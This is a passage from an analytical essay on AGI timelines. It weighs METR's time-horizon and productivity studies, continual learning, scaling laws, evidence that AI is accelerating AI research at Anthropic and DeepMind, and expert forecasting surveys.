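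One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If a programmer had one such task and nine others that took 10 hours each with or without AI, AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the programmer didn't submit the 20-hour task, the measured saving would be zero. METR therefore thinks that the true saving was probably larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but a reanalysis can't recover the tasks that nobody submitted.

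The 19% slowdown is a fair measure of the tools of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about those of December 2026. It may have occurred partly because the programmers knew things about their own projects that the AI did not. If so, AI should have helped more in the follow-up's newer and smaller projects, where there was less to know. The estimated time saving was in fact smaller for the programmers recruited from that wider range of projects, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out the explanation.

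### Why a model doesn't learn a job

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has been put to use. Many sceptics consider it the most important ability that language models lack. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that employees are valuable more for how they improve than for their initial ability. He had spent about 100 hours building language-model tools for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten and had no good way to improve it. A human editor who started at the same level, he argued, would notice mistakes, learn what the audience liked and be much more useful after six months.

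Patel compared correcting a model through its prompt to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Better notes won't solve the problem, because playing well takes practice. The comparison fits skills that are hard to put into words much better than it fits facts, since a model told that a client wants prices in euros can apply this at once.

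In the same essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he expected companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He also expects large effects once someone solves the problem, because copies of one model could work in thousands of jobs and pool what they learn. His argument therefore supports a later date for AGI, but not a slow transition when it comes.

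Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that the industry was entering the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents, as companies had been saying. He said agents couldn't retain what users told them and weren't good enough at operating a computer or at reasoning, and he thought fixing all this would take about ten years. While he was writing nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, agents had kept treating his unusual code as if it followed the standard approach found all over the internet. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since. That is a large change in four months, but it concerns programming, and an agent that writes much better code can still fail to retain information about the project after the session ends.

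Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes how much this matters. He told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and a long context might provide most of what an employee learns on the job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the view that no single missing ability holds the rest back. The study drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do, and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI was improving gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But it included only tasks that a language model could address, and those tasks don't depend on what a worker has recently learned on the job.

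### Long contexts, notes and retraining

A model can learn from its context, the text available to it while it works, without any change to its internal numbers. Worked examples in the prompt improved GPT-4's addition in unusual bases this way. But the size of the context is limited. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 20,000 tokens an hour. Several leading models accept a context of a million tokens, which holds about 50 hours of reading, or one fortieth of a 2,000-hour working year.

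Agents can get around this by writing notes and loading them in later sessions, or by condensing old material when the context fills up. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, which shows that good software can make up for a lot of forgetting within a game. Whether this works over months is much less clear, because an agent writing notes has to guess which details will matter later.

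A test closer to Patel's argument would give an agent 100 tasks from one employer, in order, with a correction after each. A second copy would start every task with no memory of the others. The measure would be

learning on the job = success with memory on the last 20 tasks − success without memory on the same 20

If new employees gained 30 percentage points under the same conditions and the agent gained 5, Patel would be right about that job. If the agent gained as much as they did, its fixed weights wouldn't matter to the employer.

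Retraining changes the model permanently, but training on a new task can make the model worse at old ones. Suppose a model had a single number θ, with a loss of (θ − 1)² on an old task and (θ − 3)² on a new one. Training on the new task alone moves θ from 1 to 3, which reduces the new loss to zero but raises the old loss from 0 to 4. Training on both leaves θ at 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real network has billions of numbers, and training can usually find settings that suit both tasks, but only if the developer keeps mixing in old examples. Companies therefore retrain in large batches. They also can't put one customer's private information into a model that every customer uses.

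Retraining also takes far more examples than people need. By age 13, a child has heard about 100 million words, while developers train a large model on about 10^13 tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from that text. Reinforcement learning is inefficient because each attempt yields so little information. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and if a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits per attempt, much less than a supervisor conveys by explaining the mistake in a sentence.

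Within a context, however, the best models now learn quickly, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Chollet would also count the experience it gained in training when judging how efficiently it learned. An employer has less reason to count it, because the developer has already paid for that training and the employer is concerned with how many corrections the next task will take. Current systems lack a cheap and reliable way to turn what they learn in a context into lasting skill.

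### Adoption, growth and jobs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. A survey had found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

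In 2026 they distinguished four processes that each take time: developing a capability, building a product, adopting it, and adapting to it. Developing a model that can draft a good contract completes only the first. A law firm needs a product that works with its own files and keeps them confidential. Its lawyers then have to use the product, and the firm has to change how it bills clients, trains junior staff and assigns responsibility for errors. Better models speed up the first process and may help with the second, but they do little to change professional rules or partners' habits.

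Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefit beyond what they pay, which is roughly half a percent of the size of the US economy. GDP leaves out most of this benefit because it counts what people spend.

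The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". These findings are useful for judging AI's effect on the economy so far, but not for judging what AI can do, because construction adds to GDP and imported chips don't, however good the models are.

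The employment figures have a similar limitation. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause. But April 2023 was only a month after GPT-4 came out, too soon for AI to have taken over much work, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A manager may also stop hiring because of what AI might do next year. Employment can therefore fall before AI can do the work, or stay high long after AI can do it.

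Patel and *AI as Normal Technology* explain the small economic effects in incompatible ways. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, think that institutions would be slow to use even a very capable system. Patel calls this an excuse for the models' weaknesses. He argues that companies hire people all the time despite the risk of choosing badly, and that an AI with human-level skills would be easier to hire because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy a good one. If he is right, slow adoption is evidence that the systems lack important abilities. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, companies could build AGI years before most offices changed, so slow adoption is hardly evidence about ability at all.

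The freelance test supports Patel's explanation, at least for the models of July 2026, because judges rejected most of the work on its quality alone. The programmers who wouldn't give up their AI tools, even for pay, are evidence that people adopt AI quickly where it helps them. Both explanations can still apply to hospitals or banks, where the law also limits what a company may delegate to software.

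### Research inside AI companies

AI companies face fewer of these barriers. They own the code, their staff are experts, and no outside client has to approve the tools. Their use of AI in their own research is therefore better evidence of what AI can do than its use in the wider economy. It also matters more for forecasts, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI closer even if nobody else used it.

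OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of coding agents' success rates. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

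OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the doubling doesn't measure improvement in ability alone. A researcher who learns what agents are good at will choose more suitable tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. A researcher who becomes more ambitious will choose harder tasks, and the rate will fall. The figures also exclude work that nobody thought of giving to an agent. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

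The researchers seem to find the agents valuable. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI doesn't pay those prices. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. METR's first trial is a reason to treat such answers with caution. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that agents that run for longer needn't produce proportionally more science, and that the number of experiments rose partly because OpenAI had more computing power.

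Google DeepMind found less effect on its overall progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but that the research has not significantly accelerated from end to end. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The human part could be anything from a short correction to most of the thinking, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how much of the work people do.

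Both companies' results are compatible with simple arithmetic. If agents do a share a of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

With a = 0.46, research would go 1.85 times as fast. But if half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, which agents can't shorten, and agents do 46% of the work in the other half, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.77 of the original time. It then goes only 1.3 times as fast. Agents can therefore do a large share of the tasks without doubling the pace of research, and the remaining human work limits the pace more as agents take over more tasks.

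DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer developments than the October report covered, or using a looser standard, since AI can contribute to many improvements without speeding up overall progress.

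Experts at a July 2025 workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed how to interpret AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as a step towards full automation, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks can't settle the question, because they may not reflect how much work companies actually automate. It proposes that companies directly track how much they automate and how this affects progress.

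## Whether recent trends in capability can continue

Forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years usually extend a trend. The best-known is the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents are typically several times faster than skilled people at the tasks they complete.

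### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

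P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that k is about 0.82, so GPT-5 should complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

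METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

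### How long until month-long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Newer models are more capable, but METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used before the November update. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 12 hours takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

Requiring 80% reliability adds several more doublings. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% reliability but only about one hour for 80%, and going from one hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. The table extends each trend from February 2026.

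| Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6 times | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The same data give dates three years apart, depending on the period and reliability chosen. The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Moving from one end of that interval to the other changes the dates for 50% reliability by 11 months at the fastest rate and by almost two years at the slowest.

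### Objections to the curve

The wide interval comes partly from a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The rest have estimated times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. At the two extreme rates in the table, a factor of 2.3 would change the dates by three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

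A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not always be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range as their time horizon grew from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the scale itself. But over the next year their time horizon grew from one hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days, and this explanation doesn't apply to tasks of that length.

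*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this criticism to all measures of AI ability, arguing that none has consistent units. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Whether progress is "exponential" therefore depends partly on the choice of measure. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting a particular achievement, such as completing a specified month-long project, but they still have to work out what the trend implies about that project.

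That step is the weakest part of the argument because METR's tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are also new to the project, like freelancers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common inference from the chart that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

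METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If messy work also follows such a trend, testing on tidy tasks only makes the forecast too early. A horizon 30 times shorter would need 4.9 extra doublings, which would take 14 months at the fastest rate and 2.6 years at the slowest.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI models' horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that they are growing more slowly too. Naam used an index of benchmark scores to estimate the METR-style horizon of the best models on 1 September, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times his central estimate for assignments inside OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, which was about 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June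 to October than the extrapolations predict.

His 26.7 hours may be too high. Even at the fastest rate in the table, an 80% horizon of one hour in February would have grown to only about five hours by September, which would make the gap with OpenAI about 25-fold. The 80% figure is also very sensitive to assignments that nobody could complete as written, an objection that Naam discusses. If one assignment in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Four months is also a short time for measuring growth, especially when researchers can change which tasks they delegate. Still, a 25-fold gap is good evidence against applying METR's hours directly to ordinary work.

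### Scaling laws and the cost of reinforcement learning

METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so it is hard to tell from the trend so far where growth might level off. Forecasters therefore also look at what produces the growth, mainly computing power, data and research.

A scaling law relates the first two to a model's loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of training over 400 language models:

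L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always reduces its term by the same proportion. Training takes about 6ND operations. If a developer divides a computing budget C between N and D to minimize the loss, the removable part of the loss is proportional to C^(−0.15).

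Halving the removable loss therefore takes about 90 times as much computation, and halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original amount. Epoch AI's 2024 reanalysis of the same experiments gives a factor closer to 50, but each halving still takes many times as much computation as the one before.

A small fall in loss can still greatly improve what a model can do. If a task takes 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.5% raises the chance of finishing from 13% to 61%. The time horizon can therefore grow exponentially while the loss falls slowly, as long as the inputs keep multiplying.

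The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress, takes even more computation to scale than pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1, showing how accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the computation spent on reinforcement learning and with the computation spent on answering. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in answering computation. An improvement that takes 100 times more computation when answering would therefore take 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

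Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning rapidly at first because they started by spending little on it. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to their combined cost, but when it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the combined cost by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January figures, therefore predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

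Measurements from late 2026 don't yet show such a slowdown. Ord's ratio comes from one model on one kind of test, and developers have since had time to find better training methods and more varied tasks. His point about budgets is harder to dismiss, because any method whose gains depend on the logarithm of spending will slow down once companies can no longer multiply their spending.

### Text, chips, power and money

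By some estimates, developers will run short of human text before they run short of computing power. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. The 300 trillion estimate is ten times the 30 trillion tokens in LeCun's comparison with a child. Since the best amount of training data grows roughly with the square root of the computation used for training, ten times the text would be enough for about 100 times the computation. Developers can also repeat text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same data up to four times works almost as well as training on new data.

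Artificial data can extend the supply of training text, but mainly where a computer can check it, as with programming problems. Computers can't check answers about history or management in the same way, and models that train indiscriminately on other models' output can get worse. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress more in those subjects than in programming.

Chips and electricity set looser limits for now. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a company could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. The cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $80 billion in five years.

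Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, so a lack of money hasn't stopped the growth yet. But if this spending doubled every year, it would exceed the output of the US economy within six years. Its growth must slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

Better algorithms can partly compensate for slower growth in computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. If computation also grows fourfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to an 11-fold annual increase in computation. If computation stopped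 growing, progress measured on a logarithmic scale would continue at a little over 40% of its former pace. This assumes that researchers could keep finding improvements just as quickly without more computing power for their experiments.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could also find such improvements itself, and the curve might then steepen even after investment levelled off. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes AI researchers s times as productive, but the next doubling takes m times as much research effort because researchers find the easier ideas first. Each doubling then takes m/s times as long as the last. If m = 2, s = 3 and the first doubling takes 8 months, the next two take 5.3 and 3.6 months. The formula would fit endless doublings into 24 months, though physical limits would intervene. If m = 3 and s = 2, the doublings take 8, 12 and 18 months, so progress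 slows even though AI keeps making researchers more productive. Evidence that AI helps with research is therefore not enough to predict a steepening curve.

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. Capabilities there advanced about twice as fast as before in the year to October 2026, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They conclude that AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their own forecasting model had given this a probability below 4%.

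Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more productive the researchers must have become. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. Progress comes from both more computation and better algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit a year and total progress doubles from two units to four while computation grows as before, algorithms must contribute three units instead of one. Improving algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

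research output = √(labour × computation for experiments)

and tripling the output with the same computation takes nine times the labour. Cotra's estimate is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff report about 12. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR's own trial with programmers showed how badly people can overestimate such gains. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling.

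Anthropic's larger models might explain some of the apparent acceleration in capability. The public evidence for it is mainly a chart of scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding unreleased models makes a single jump much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the chart well, which would mean the acceleration is real but smaller.

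The index may also exaggerate how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which companies hadn't targeted in the same way.

METR had more evidence than a chart, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says even the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears most directly on m and s, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models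 posed a low catastrophic risk but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Google DeepMind is the main counterexample, since Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration there in October. The DeepMind chief's later remark about recursive self-improvement may still be consistent with that finding. The News International links self-improvement to the company's faster launch schedule as well as its recent progress, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

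Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or METR and Google may have applied different standards. If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, DeepMind's progress should also speed up as its models become equally useful to its researchers. If it doesn't, larger models or some other cause specific to Anthropic would better explain what METR saw.

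## Forecasts, surveys and the record of past predictions

People who have seen the same trends give dates for AGI that are decades apart. They often define AGI differently, and some gave their dates before the most recent evidence was available, but these differences don't explain all of the disagreement.

### What the surveys asked

About 76% of the 475 respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Sceptics cite this survey result more often than any other. It concerns how AGI might be reached, not when, yet Bouchard (2025) lists it among the reasons to doubt that AGI is near in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

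The largest survey that did ask for dates is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines that could do every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone can't come after the first, and the 69-year gap must come from the wording. The 50% date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the method of analysis can also change the result. Each respondent gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then had to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

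The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it questioned a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

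These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the experts' unconditional forecasts. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional 50% date some years after 2050.

Asking what the panel will agree on can also cause confusion. In an earlier round, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the Institute at first presented the average answer, 23%, as a probability. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would say so could answer 23% while seeing no chance of a majority. The Institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed this out. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because panelists estimate the probability of a majority.

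Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in November. He means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much lower standard than beating top professionals in every office job. Legg has changed his mind less than most forecasters. In a 2011 blog post, he gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AI.

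Different definitions can explain much of the gap between Legg and the panel, but not the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This requires at least as much ability as the panel's definition, but not a commercial product, a maximum price or a majority vote. Those conditions are unlikely to explain a gap of two decades. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, so its next forecasts may give earlier dates.

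### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
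| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. The milestones come at different stages, so the table's rows aren't directly comparable.

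*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though newspapers often reported that the group was confident about that date. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is much later. By publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author with a later median, suggested reading the scenario as one in which progress is faster than in about 80% of possible futures.

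Later in 2025, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his dates were a bit later still, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Recent results gave some reason for this. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

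Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passed eight hours. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. At his new doubling rate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that no one knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

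The November revision depends mainly on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

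Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate dates from the acceleration. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figures, gave a median of February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from one company, which makes the agreement between these methods less reassuring. The main model had also assigned the acceleration a very low probability, so it may be wrong about what happens next. But the forecasters reported this failure along with their new dates, which makes their work easier to check than most predictions in this field.

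Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). If both groups revised their dates because of METR's report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Base rates and incentives

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving quickly and rejects the description of current systems as stochastic parrots. He doubts that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that "crazy things rarely happen", so a prediction of the fastest change in human history needs exceptionally strong evidence.

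Bayes' rule shows how much evidence that is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

The probability someone assigns to a claim after seeing evidence depends heavily on the probability they started with, and history doesn't provide a single correct starting point. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends up at odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. Someone who starts at one in a thousand ends up at only about 2%.

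A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised gives one possible starting point. If something has failed to happen in each of N years, and nothing else is known about it, then

chance that it happens within the next n years = n / (N + n + 1)

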